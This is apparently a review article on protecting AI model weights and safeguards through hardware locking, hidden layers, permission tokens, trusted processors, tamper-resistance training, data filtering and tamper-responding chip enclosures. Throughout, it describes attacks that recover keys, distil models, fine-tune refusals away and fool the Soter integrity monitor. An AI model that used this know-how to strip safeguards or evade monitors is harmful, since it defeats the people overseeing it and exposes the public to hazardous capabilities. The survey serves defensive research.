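| Reset of output registers | Ordinary | 66 | Very high | High | 0.1 seconds |
| Reset of output registers | Fracturable | 79 | Very high | High | 0.08 seconds |

The overheads appear to compare each redacted module with its original version, so they would be smaller as a share of the whole accelerator.

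The attack was Break & Unroll, which Rezaei had helped to develop. It recovered seven of the eight bitstreams in under 100 seconds each. It failed on the convolution controller with ordinary tables, where it required 112 copies of the circuit and reached the six-hour limit. Other groups allowed 48 hours. The same controller with fracturable tables had a bitstream only 9% shorter, and the attack recovered it in 81 seconds.

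According to the paper's conclusion, the attack timed out on a different module, the weight-memory controller, which was redacted with "reasonable" overhead. In the reported results, however, the attack recovered that controller's bitstream in 99 seconds. The only fabric that resisted the attack increased the area by 145%, so the experiments did not find a fabric that combined resistance with low area overhead.

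The researchers chose modules whose errors would spread through the system, but did not report how much a wrong bitstream reduces a network's accuracy. They also left the weights unprotected. Anyone who obtained the weights could run the network on another processor without retraining it, so this kind of redaction ties a recipient to the chip only if something else keeps the weights on it.

### Weights that need a key

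*Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) describes the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), a scheme meant to make published weights useless on unapproved chips. The developer trains a network with a secret key as part of the calculation, then publishes the weights and puts the key only in approved chips.

*RBNN* (2021) explains that the output of a neuron in an HPNN depends on both its usual input and the key. For example, suppose a key bit of 1 reverses the sign of a neuron's weighted sum, and the neuron then replaces negative numbers with 0. If the sum is 3, the neuron outputs 3 when the key bit is 0, and 0 when it is 1. During training, the weights adapt to the key's effects. On a computer without the key, many neurons give the wrong output, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

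Without the key, accuracy fell by 73% to 80% across several networks and data sets, leaving at most 27%, so these networks needed the hidden part. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested fine-tuning attacks on the published weights and report that the scheme withstood them.

The key itself proved easier to attack. *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes an attack that recovers HPNN keys by comparing inputs and outputs, and reports that the attack is accurate and efficient on large networks. The paper concludes that HPNN-style locking, including any variant its researchers could foresee, is insecure on deep networks. An attacker who has the key can run the published weights anywhere at full accuracy, without retraining. The earlier fine-tuning test could not have revealed this weakness because it measured only how well an attacker does without the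 key.

The scheme may also restrict honest recipients. According to *RBNN*, whoever trains an HPNN has to know the key. The chip is meant to hide the key from the chip's owner, so a recipient who wanted to adapt the network to a new task would probably need the developer's help.

Later proposals changed where the key comes from. *RBNN* notes that many cheaper devices cannot store a key securely, so it derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences in a device's memory. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) describes ways to tie a network to a single device, a device model or a whole family of devices. If such a lock held, the recipient could not avoid a chip-based filter by using other hardware. But the lock only identifies the device, so it lets an approved device answer harmful requests as well as harmless ones.

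An attacker who cannot recover the key can still train a new network on the locked network's outputs, a technique called distillation. Grailoo, Abideen and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP*, therefore consider hiding weights behind a key inadequate. They propose altering a network's predictions to make them poor training material. A developer can do less of this with an openly distributed model, because its recipients are supposed to get good answers.

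### A wrong key that causes selective errors

A network that needs a key may still partly work with the wrong one. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) considers a foundry that makes extra copies of a locked accelerator and wants to sell them with a hidden fault. The foundry can only choose the key; it does not have the training data and cannot change the network that will run on the chip.

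The accelerators used ordinary logic locking, not HPNN or an eFPGA. With a wrong key, locks such as SARLock and Anti-SAT give wrong outputs for very few inputs, but Xu and colleagues showed that some wrong keys cause errors that affect one class of images much more than others. In their largest test, on the image-recognition network ResNeXt29, the chosen key reduced accuracy by 74% for the targeted class and by an average of 1.7% for the rest. They found such a key for every accelerator they tested.

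A buyer who checked such a chip on a general mix of images might see nothing wrong. Average accuracy under a wrong key is therefore a poor measure of how much a network depends on a lock, because a wrong key can destroy one of the network's abilities while leaving most others almost intact. A wrong bitstream in a redacted accelerator would probably do wider damage, because redaction replaces whole modules, but Xu and colleagues did not test redacted designs.

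### Hiding a few layers of a language model

A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which changes the numbers that represent the text. In *Position*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) propose SOLID, a framework that would give customers most of these layers openly and keep a few in secure hardware on the customers' premises. Customers could keep their data private and still fine-tune the open layers.

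Huang and colleagues assume a strong attacker who knows the structure of every layer and the weights of the open ones. The attacker can also query the complete model and observe the hidden layers' outputs. To build a copy, the attacker replaces the hidden layers with randomly initialised ones and trains on 51,000 examples. Huang and colleagues tried three versions of this attack. In the first, the attacker trained the whole model on the original's answers, and in the second, only the replacement layers. In the third, the attacker trained the replacement layers directly on the hidden layers' outputs.

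They measured success with a distillation ratio, the copy's test score divided by the original's. A copy that scores 40 where the original scores 80 has a ratio of 50%. These are the averages for the first version of the attack:

| Model | Share hidden by SOLID | Ratio with SOLID | Ratio with only the last layer hidden | Ratio with every layer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 2.5% | 21.9% | 77.9% | 22.8% |
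| Llama2-7B | 3.2% | 25.3% | 86.5% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.2% | 22.5% | 73.7% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 6.3% | 23.9% | 88.9% | 22.4% |

SOLID hides the first one or two layers of a model. Its text gives the hidden share of Llama2-70B as 1.25%, but its results list 2.5%, which matches two of the model's 80 layers.

A ratio of 22% overstates the copies' abilities. On two tests with two possible answers per question, the copy of Llama2-70B kept 63% and 69% of the original's score, about what guessing would achieve. It scored about zero on programming and trivia questions. The other two versions of the attack did no better. By contrast, when only the last layer was missing, the copy's average score for commonsense reasoning was 73, compared with 74 for the original.

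Protection depended heavily on which layer was hidden. In Llama2-7B, hiding any one of roughly the first 14 layers kept the ratio near 20%, and hiding a later one protected the model less. In Phi-2, only the first few layers gave good protection. A plausible reason is that an error in the first layer affects every layer after it, while an attacker who lacks only the last layer still has correct results from all the earlier layers.

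Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for hiding early layers. They prove that a simplified, infinitely deep model has a transition point. If the hidden layer comes before this point and the attacker's replacement weights include any continuous random variation, the copy ends up representing every word by a multiple of the same vector, so it loses almost all the information in the text. Because the theorem applies however small the variation is, taken literally it implies that even tiny rounding errors in one early layer would make a copy fail. Real models have finite depth and do not fail this way, so the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

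In the experiments, the hidden layers resisted an attacker with 51,000 examples, far fewer than developers use to train language models. A recipient who could query the model without limit could collect many more. SOLID uses a shortcut to choose how many layers to hide. It fills the first layers with random numbers, measures the model's loss (how badly it predicts text), and randomizes more layers until the loss is at least 95% of the loss with every layer random. This measures how much the model depends on those layers before anyone tries to repair it. The shortcut assumes that the attacker's training will change the weights only slightly, an assumption that becomes less reliable with longer training.

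Recipients could still customise the models to a large extent. On six kinds of task, fine-tuning a model protected by SOLID gave results within 4% of fine-tuning a fully open one. Hiding more layers made fine-tuning less effective. Llama2-7B's accuracy after fine-tuning for mathematics fell from 29% with one hidden layer to 21% with five.

This flexibility is a problem for anyone who wants to preserve a safeguard. One of the six tasks was alignment, training that shapes how a model responds to people and that developers also use to teach refusals. If a recipient can do this training almost as well as on an open model, they can probably train refusals away, although Huang and colleagues did not test that. The recipient would not have to copy or remove the hidden layers, which would keep working and help produce the harmful answers.

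A hidden layer could prevent this only if it also checked the request. The early layers that are hardest to replace are poorly suited to this, because the model has done little by that point to relate the words of the request to one another.

### Asking the owner's permission for each answer

*OML* proposes a different division, in which the owner keeps a small computation and distributes the rest. The user computes a short code from each request and sends it to the owner. The owner uses a secret key to turn the code into a permission token, and the user runs the model on the request and the token. The model gives poor answers without a valid token. In slides for a talk on *OML*, Zerui Cheng calls the owner's part the "critical compute" and suggests that several parties could share it.

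The simplest version puts a token check in front of an ordinary model. *OML* rejects this design because an attacker who can read the program will find the check and delete it. The model's calculations have to depend on the check so heavily that removing it would be as hard as retraining the model from scratch.

Cheng and the other researchers prove three results about how far this is possible. The first is that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted queries, because such an attacker could learn the model from its answers.

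The second result is that a secure scheme exists if there is a practical form of indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two programs with identical behaviour a scrambled version came from. The proof is short, but it assumes the difficult part, which is that some equivalent program exists from which the check cannot be separated.

The third result concerns the number of answers an attacker needs. An attacker can learn to imitate the model with an average squared error of at most ε, and a chance of failure of at most δ, after

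N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

permitted answers, where d measures how complex the model can be and C is a constant. Halving the allowed error quadruples the number of answers in this bound. The owner would have to stop issuing tokens before an attacker had enough, but the value of C is unknown, so the formula does not provide an actual limit for a language model. Any limit would also apply to honest recipients, who may use a model millions of times.

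*OML* compares several ways to build the scheme:

| Construction | Protection against someone who can read the program | Extra computation | Can the recipient modify the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled software | Low | Negligible | No |
| Trusted execution environment | Strong, if the hardware is sound | Moderate | Yes |
| Computing on encrypted data | Strong | Often 1,000 to 100,000 times as much | Yes |
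| Fingerprints | Partial | Low | Yes |

Melange, a mixed design, would put a small core in a TEE or encrypt it, and scramble the software around it. The paper gives "routing heads or safety gates" as examples of what the core might contain. A core with a safety gate would be close to a protected safety component, but the researchers describe the design without testing it. A recipient could also still leave out the safety gate, because a model can usually give good answers without one, though not without its routing heads.

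The experiments tested only one construction, fingerprinting, which hides nothing that the model needs. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a set of secret questions, then asks online services those questions to find out which ones run the model without permission. If a service fails to register a share α of its queries, the owner has a probability of 1 − (1 − α)^n of catching it with n questions. If it hides a tenth of its queries, 50 questions give the owner a 99.5% chance. A model with about seven billion parameters could hold around 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy. When a model held up to 2,000, at least half survived ordinary fine-tuning. These tests show that a hidden behaviour can persist through retraining by someone who isn't trying to remove it. Cheng acknowledges in the *OML* slides that the method misses private use and detects unauthorised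 use only after it has happened, which may increase safety risks.

A permission scheme also involves a tradeoff between the user's privacy and the owner's control over content. If h(x) conceals the request, as it would with the cryptographic commitment that *OML* gives as an example, the owner can decide who uses the model and how often but cannot see what they ask. To refuse harmful requests, the owner would have to either read them, which would remove much of the privacy that makes local models attractive, or rely on a check that runs on the recipient's own machine.

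### Scrambled weights and a trusted processor

Other designs keep a secret in a TEE and leave most of the computation to an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), which is much faster. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) criticizes splitting a model by layers, because the open layers still reveal part of the model and the GPU is underused. The paper examines newer designs that scramble the weights instead. The recipient holds all the weights in a secret order, so they are useless without the TEE, which rearranges the data to match.

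The TEE also has to hide the data it sends to the GPU, since the data could reveal the secret order, so it adds random numbers, called masks. Suppose the GPU has to multiply 5 by 3 without receiving the 5. The TEE adds a mask of 4 and sends 9, the GPU returns 27, and the TEE subtracts 4 × 3 = 12 to get 15. But in a real layer, working out the amount to subtract for a new mask takes as much computation as the multiplication that the TEE passed to the GPU.

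Saini and colleagues measured the delay from masking on Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters. With a new mask for every step, the first word of an answer took 187 seconds. Preparing a small set of masks in advance and combining them at random reduced this to 3.6 seconds. This speedup gives designers a strong incentive to reuse masks, but reuse makes the combined masks predictable enough for an attacker to recover the secret order.

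| Version of Llama 3 8B | Score on a mathematics test | Speed (tokens per second) | Needs the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 82.34% | 240 | No |
| Shielded, with reused masks | 82.34% | 18 | Yes |
| Rebuilt by the attacker | 82.34% | 240 | No |

The rebuilt model was an exact copy. On a single processor thread, recovering one layer's secrets took about six minutes for this model and 101 minutes for one with 405 billion parameters. At that rate, recovering the secrets of all 32 layers of the smaller model would take a little over three hours. Preparing more masks slowed the attack but did not stop it.

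Saini and colleagues assume that the TEE is perfectly secure, so their attack does not depend on any fault in it. They tested the attack on simulations of the designs, not on commercial products. It does not apply to a system that uses a new mask each time, but that system is 37 to 55 times slower than one that is already 13 times slower than the unprotected model.

The researchers did not try to fine-tune the scrambled model to work without the TEE, and an attacker who could get an exact copy would have no reason to. Scrambled weights and HPNN both make a model depend almost completely on a secret key, but the recipient already has the weights and needs only the key to have the complete model. An attacker on SOLID has to relearn weights that were never handed over, and the attacks in the published tests did not come close to producing an exact copy.

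Saini and colleagues also broke a protection that resembles a monitor. In a system called Soter, the TEE mixes test calculations with known answers into the work it sends to the GPU. A wrong answer shows that someone has interfered with the computation. To save time, Soter builds its tests from a small fixed set, which let the attackers distinguish them from real work. They could then answer every test correctly and alter the other calculations undetected. A second system, TSQP, uses the same mechanism.

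Newer processors and GPUs are beginning to make it possible to run an entire large model inside a TEE, which would remove the need for masks and test calculations. According to Saini and colleagues, the scarcity of this hardware still limits its use.

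## Tampering tests on open-weight models

HPNN, SOLID and the scrambled-weight designs keep a secret from the recipient. Other researchers have tried to protect safeguards in weights that the recipient can read and change freely, without a secret or special hardware. To test such a safeguard, they try to undo it, usually by fine-tuning, and measure how much of the unwanted ability comes back. They often measure the effort in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly using a small batch of examples.

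### TAR and its retests

By mid-2024, researchers had shown that a few steps of fine-tuning could undo ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that safeguards built with their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), withstood hundreds of steps.

TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and rehearses attacks on it. In each of 750 rounds, the developer simulates fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps, measures how well the safeguard has survived, and adjusts the original weights so that it survives the next attacks better. The training minimises

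λ_TR × L_TR + λ_retain × L_retain

where L_TR measures how far the safeguard has failed after a simulated attack, L_retain measures damage to the model's other abilities, and the two λ values set how much each counts. Results depended heavily on the choice of L_TR. When it rewarded the model simply for making the attacker's training go badly, the simulated attacker struggled for a few steps and then recovered. Rewarding the model for staying uncertain about hazardous text held the attacker back for all 64 steps.

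The main test used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but require expert knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. Guessing would score 25%. Tamirisa and colleagues ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, on an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. For comparison, they ran the same attacks against RMU, an earlier "unlearning" method, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model.

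| Domain | Unprotected model | TAR before tampering | TAR after tampering (average) | RMU after tampering (average) | General knowledge, unprotected and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

TAR lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was also much less effective at protecting refusals than at restricting knowledge. After tampering, 63.9% of harmful test prompts succeeded against models trained with TAR, compared with 72.5% against models with ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning that its training had not simulated.

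Tamirisa and colleagues first posted the paper in August 2024 and revised it in February 2025. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version made a stronger claim, resistance to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues reran three of the original tests on the released biology model, five times each with different random seeds. The best run of each test raised the biology score above 60%, not far below the unprotected model's score. An average over many attacks hides this weakness, because an attacker can try several times and keep the best result.

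Fine-tuning the model only on text it was still supposed to understand after TAR, with no hazardous material, restored most of its biology score, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. An earlier release had scored above 45% without any tampering when the questions were in a different format. The later release fixed this but became overcautious about harmless biology questions.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on the same Llama model. These are the results for four of them:

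| Method | Biology score before attack | Biology score after the strongest tampering | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 71% | 7.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 7.6 |

TAR resisted tampering best, but the model treated with it could barely write. Che and colleagues use an "unlearning score", which is the fall in hazardous knowledge minus the fall in general ability, divided by the largest possible fall in hazardous knowledge. TAR lowered the hazardous biology score by 42 of a possible 45 points and general ability by 38, so it scored (42 − 38) / 45, or 0.09. Circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text, scored 0.96 before tampering. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps.

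Qi and colleagues had recovered much more from TAR than the 36% in this comparison. The difference may come from the attacks or from the models, since Che and colleagues trained most of their TAR versions themselves. Designers often report that their own methods withstand thousands of training examples or more. In their March 2026 review of open-weight safeguards, however, Casper and colleagues put the best tamper resistance confirmed by outside testers at several hundred fine-tuning steps. They add that methods that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

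### Guarding a capability and leaving it out

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests but leaves the underlying capability in place. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of that capability becomes available when safeguards are removed. It defines a model's effective dangerous capability as its accuracy on the WMDP benchmark multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The "safety gap" is the difference between this score with and without the safeguards. For example, a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests scores 0.04. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 90%, the score rises to 0.72, and the safety gap is 0.68.

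The tests covered Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest. The gap in dangerous capability between models with and without safeguards therefore grew with model size. Some ways of removing the safeguards lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but another had almost no effect.

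The product is a rough measure. A model that complied with every request but answered at random would score 0.25, and accuracy on harmless questions does not guarantee useful answers to dangerous ones. These models also had ordinary safeguards that were not designed to resist tampering. Still, the results show that refusal training had changed which requests the models would answer while barely affecting their underlying knowledge.

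A safety filter restricts access to what a model has learned but does not remove it, even if the filter sits in hardware that nobody can read.

A developer can instead keep hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never acquires the capability. If the knowledge is already in the weights and only guarded, a few examples, or even unrelated text, may be enough to bring it out. If the model never learned it, a recipient has to find suitable material and train the model on enough of it. Stripped-functionality locking similarly leaves part of a chip's function out, but the correct key restores it.

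Qi and colleagues propose distinguishing the two cases by training the model on data that doesn't contain the knowledge in question. If the model really lacks that knowledge, this training should not bring it back, but with TAR it did.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried omission by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They wanted models that knew little about the biology most relevant to weapons but were otherwise normal.

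Their filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms from a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 hazard-related biology papers. About 92% of documents had fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, can then read the rest and decide which to discard. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

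Training had a main phase of 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and a final phase of 50 billion that included more specialised text. The "strong" filter discarded every document that the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% in the main phase and 9.4% in the final one. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared and discarded only 5%. All the models trained on the same total amount of text.

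O'Brien and colleagues also had to change the WMDP biology test, because a model that knows no biology can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. For a harder version with 1,076 questions, they scored each possible answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options.

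Before any tampering, filtering did about as well as circuit breaking applied to an unfiltered model. Circuit breaking was slightly better on the multiple-choice questions. Filtering was slightly better on the harder version, where the filtered models scored no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazard-related biology text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after training could withstand. The training material was the same collection of papers that the word list came from, which made the test more demanding because the attacker had the kind of text that the filter had removed. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, the test that TAR had failed, did not improve the filtered models' hazardous biology scores, whereas circuit breaking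 quickly stopped working.

Filtering did not perform best in every comparison. Direct manipulation of the model's internal signals was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions, though not on the harder version. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it improved the model's general test-taking tricks rather than its knowledge of biology. They left TAR out of the comparison because training it was expensive and unreliable.

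They point out that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing power, because making the WMDP questions and data sets cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. Casper and colleagues are less sure, noting that even attacks of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows whether the need for data would hold an attacker back much.

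The models were also weak for their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original biology questions, and did not teach the models to follow instructions. Larger models may learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. In their review, Casper and colleagues describe mixed results elsewhere, including a 2025 study that found filtering ineffective when applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific or engineering domain, and less well for narrow topics. O'Brien and Casper led both the filtering experiments and the review, so the review is not an independent judgement of the experiments.

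### Information in the prompt and unwanted tendencies

A model that lacks some knowledge can still use that knowledge when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the summaries of hazard-related biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the summary, but models with circuit breaking did not, because circuit breaking interferes with how a model processes such text.

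Combining filtering with circuit breaking also protected better against several other attacks. But circuit breaking is a guard that the recipient can remove. No model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the summary supplied.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds, since a recipient who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search the web more effectively than novices, so a model that knows a field may also be better at finding and combining sources. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

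Filtering training data also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. Other groups removed toxic or generally harmful text, and some of their models were easier to prompt into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn a precise scientific fact, but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests from almost any text. If they are right, leaving text out of training cannot replace, for example, a filter that blocks abusive language.

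Besides filtering out information about hazardous biology, researchers trained models on false information about it. They used a language model to rewrite papers with errors, some subtle and some obvious. The false documents gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the scores they were supposed to lower, probably because even false biology taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

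### Removing a capability after training

Filtering requires a developer to decide what to leave out before training begins. Often a developer learns that a model has a dangerous capability only by testing the finished model. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, looked for a method that could deal with this. They set three requirements:

- It must remove a chosen capability from a finished model.
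- The removal must withstand attempts to restore the capability, including fine-tuning.
- Neighbouring and unrelated skills must survive.

The damage to skills worth keeping must not exceed ε, and the model's score on the removed capability must not exceed τ under any attack within a given budget or any way of prompting it. This standard is stricter than the averages in the original TAR tests because a model fails if even one attack succeeds.

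Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, used harmless subjects such as geography, the names of film directors and the programming language Perl as stand-ins for dangerous capabilities. They tested public models with 67 million to eight billion parameters. No method met all three requirements.

Some models kept facts that they appeared to have lost. Two protected versions of an eight-billion-parameter model refused all 159 test questions about geography, such as the capital of Canada. But when the correct answer was among several suggestions, they picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model. This result is weaker than it looks, because a much smaller model had made the suggestions. Including the questions where the correct answer was missing from the list, the small model's most frequent suggestion was right 85% of the time, and the protected models were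 right 84% of the time.

Skills were hard to remove without overshooting. In one run, Proud and Fram edited all 36 layers of a model that could originally solve 94% of a set of Perl problems. Its success rate declined slowly at first and then dropped from 46% to 11% within six training steps. Edits this broad often damaged the model's ability in Bash, another programming language, before they had removed enough of its Perl ability. When they edited a single layer instead, all five attempts stopped at the chosen level of Perl ability without exceeding the damage limits. But each of those models regained at least half of its lost Perl ability after training on eight examples.

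Gentle edits can also disappear when a developer saves the model. Training software keeps each weight at high precision, but developers usually release weights in a format with fewer digits. In a common 16-bit format, the next value above 1 is about 1.008, so a weight that training moved from 1 to 1.003 is rounded back to 1. With two of the methods, the edit's effect was between 2.3 and 7.2 times smaller in the saved model than in the model during training. A developer who tests only the high-precision version may therefore release a model with a weaker safeguard than the one they measured.

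Proud and Fram then tried to find the weights or internal features that held a piece of knowledge and remove only those. None of the four methods they tried clearly beat edits made without locating them. In the best documented case, which involved film directors, removing the parts that one method identified lowered accuracy from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it began to damage knowledge of other films. Proud and Fram attribute such failures partly to training, which scatters related concepts across shared weights.

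A chip designer using redaction can choose a module to hide, but a trained model has no separate module for a dangerous skill. Proud and Fram plan to test training methods that would put a model's knowledge of a chosen subject in its own set of weights, which a developer could delete before release.

They conclude that removal after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". The evidence comes from small models and harmless subjects, and several experiments were exploratory. They did not test data filtering, so their results do not count against it. They also used only limited attacks, so a capability they failed to restore might still be recoverable.

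### The price of leaving something out

Hazardous knowledge often has legitimate uses. The WMDP biology questions, for example, cover viral vectors, which researchers use to carry genes into cells. Removing that knowledge makes a model less useful to them, and an open-weight developer can't restore it only for people with a legitimate need. A company that hosts its own model could let trusted users consult a restricted database, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. With open weights, anyone who has the relevant documents can supply them to the model.

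Filters also discard more than they need to. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately accepted this, and Casper and colleagues note that many of the discarded documents were harmless. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on standard tests of other subjects, but such tests could easily miss a loss in a specialised field. The loss could be much greater in cybersecurity, because the skills needed to attack a system overlap heavily with those needed to defend it, and it is not yet known whether filtering can separate them.

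Mistakes are expensive because a developer may discover only after a long training run that a filter missed something, and correcting it could mean training the model again from the beginning.

Recipients can restore what a developer has left out if they have the data and are willing to pay for the training. A laboratory that needs the missing biology for its own work can do this, but so can someone with worse intentions, who could then publish the retrained model. As Proud and Fram point out, an attacker with enough computing power could even train a new model from scratch, so no change to the weights can make recovery impossible.

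## Untested proposals for hardware that enforces safeguards

Because recipients can retrain published weights, several proposals would move the controls from the model to the machine that runs it. Some of the parts exist, but none of these proposals includes an experiment in which the machine's owner tries to remove a safeguard.

### A guarantee processor next to the AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. Data could enter or leave the AI chip only through the guarantee processor, which could record, encrypt or block it. The main purpose of the design, called flexHEG, is to let governments check one another's AI development without learning one another's secrets.

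A verification-only flexHEG device would let its owner run anything, and its guarantee processor would sign statements about what ran. In a device that also enforces rules, the guarantee processor would block any work that breaks them.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe in detail one check, which counts the operations used to train a model. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its chip performs. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a list of every chip that contributed to the data, with a count for each. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own list and keeps the higher of the two counts for chips already listed.

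The list prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With only a running total, chip A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, so the total is 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take about 30 megabytes.

This check would not protect a safeguard, because the few fine-tuning steps that remove refusals add almost nothing to the total. "Controlled deployment", as Petrie and colleagues call it, would come closer. A developer would encrypt a model so that only approved flexHEG devices could decrypt it, and those devices would run it only with particular safeguards switched on. The owner could use the model in private but could not copy the weights or turn off the safeguards.

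Aarne and Petrie (2025) also suggest, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, that the guarantee processor could run simple detectors that block some kinds of risky biological data. This would be close to a safety filter in protected hardware. They do not expect chips to recognise misuse in general, because harmful and harmless uses can involve the same computation. For example, a model searches software for vulnerabilities in the same way whether its user wants to fix or exploit them.

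Petrie and Aarne suggest running some of the guarantee processor's logic on an FPGA to make it easier to inspect, which is nearly the opposite of redaction's purpose. The designers would publish the configuration so that rival governments could check it for hidden functions, and the FPGA's regular structure would make physical alterations easier to spot. FlexHEG relies on secret keys and a strong enclosure, so an attacker who knew every rule would still have to get past the enclosure.

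### What happens when someone opens the enclosure

The enclosure could contain a fine mesh of wires whose electrical resistance changes if someone cuts or drills through it. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in voltage or temperature, and a battery could keep them running when the power is off. If a sensor detected tampering, the device would erase its secret keys and data. It could then no longer sign statements or decrypt models.

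Erasing the keys protects the secrets but leaves a working AI chip, which the owner could use without restrictions. Petrie and Aarne therefore describe ways to destroy the chip as well. Charged capacitors could send a damaging voltage through it, and it might be possible to add them to existing chips. Manufacturers of new chips could include thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, and design the chip to fail once they close. A more experimental option is to fit the chip with a reactive material that burns when it receives an electrical pulse.

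The enclosure would also have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. IBM and Private Machines already sell small security devices that respond to tampering and have the highest rating under a standard US certification. Nobody has publicly broken the current devices, but Petrie and Aarne think national governments can probably defeat the best enclosures available.

Training a large model in secret would require tampering with many chips, but Aarne and Petrie note that tampering with one may be enough to steal a model. They propose testing a random sample of perhaps one new device in a thousand. Inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one altered device if someone had altered 1,000 during manufacture, but only a 0.1% chance if someone had altered one. A thief who copied the weights out of a single altered device could publish them, and the enclosures around the other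 devices would then no longer protect the model's safeguards.

### Published weights and older chips

Petrie and colleagues come closest to the case of open-weight models when they consider weights that leave flexHEG devices unencrypted. People could fine-tune or combine such weights on other hardware, and the resulting models might exceed the rules' limits. Petrie and colleagues think the gain would probably be no larger than that from training with ten times as much computing power, and they suggest setting cautious limits on which models may leave the devices unencrypted.

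Under this arrangement, developers could publish less capable models, but flexHEG would not protect those models' safeguards on other hardware. More capable models would stay inside approved devices and would no longer be open-weight.

Aarne and Petrie propose a register of existing data-centre chips, but think governments could probably exempt consumer graphics cards. They accept that malicious users could run and fine-tune models on these cards, but argue that they would be unlikely to obtain a powerful model's weights. That argument fails if the developer has published the weights.

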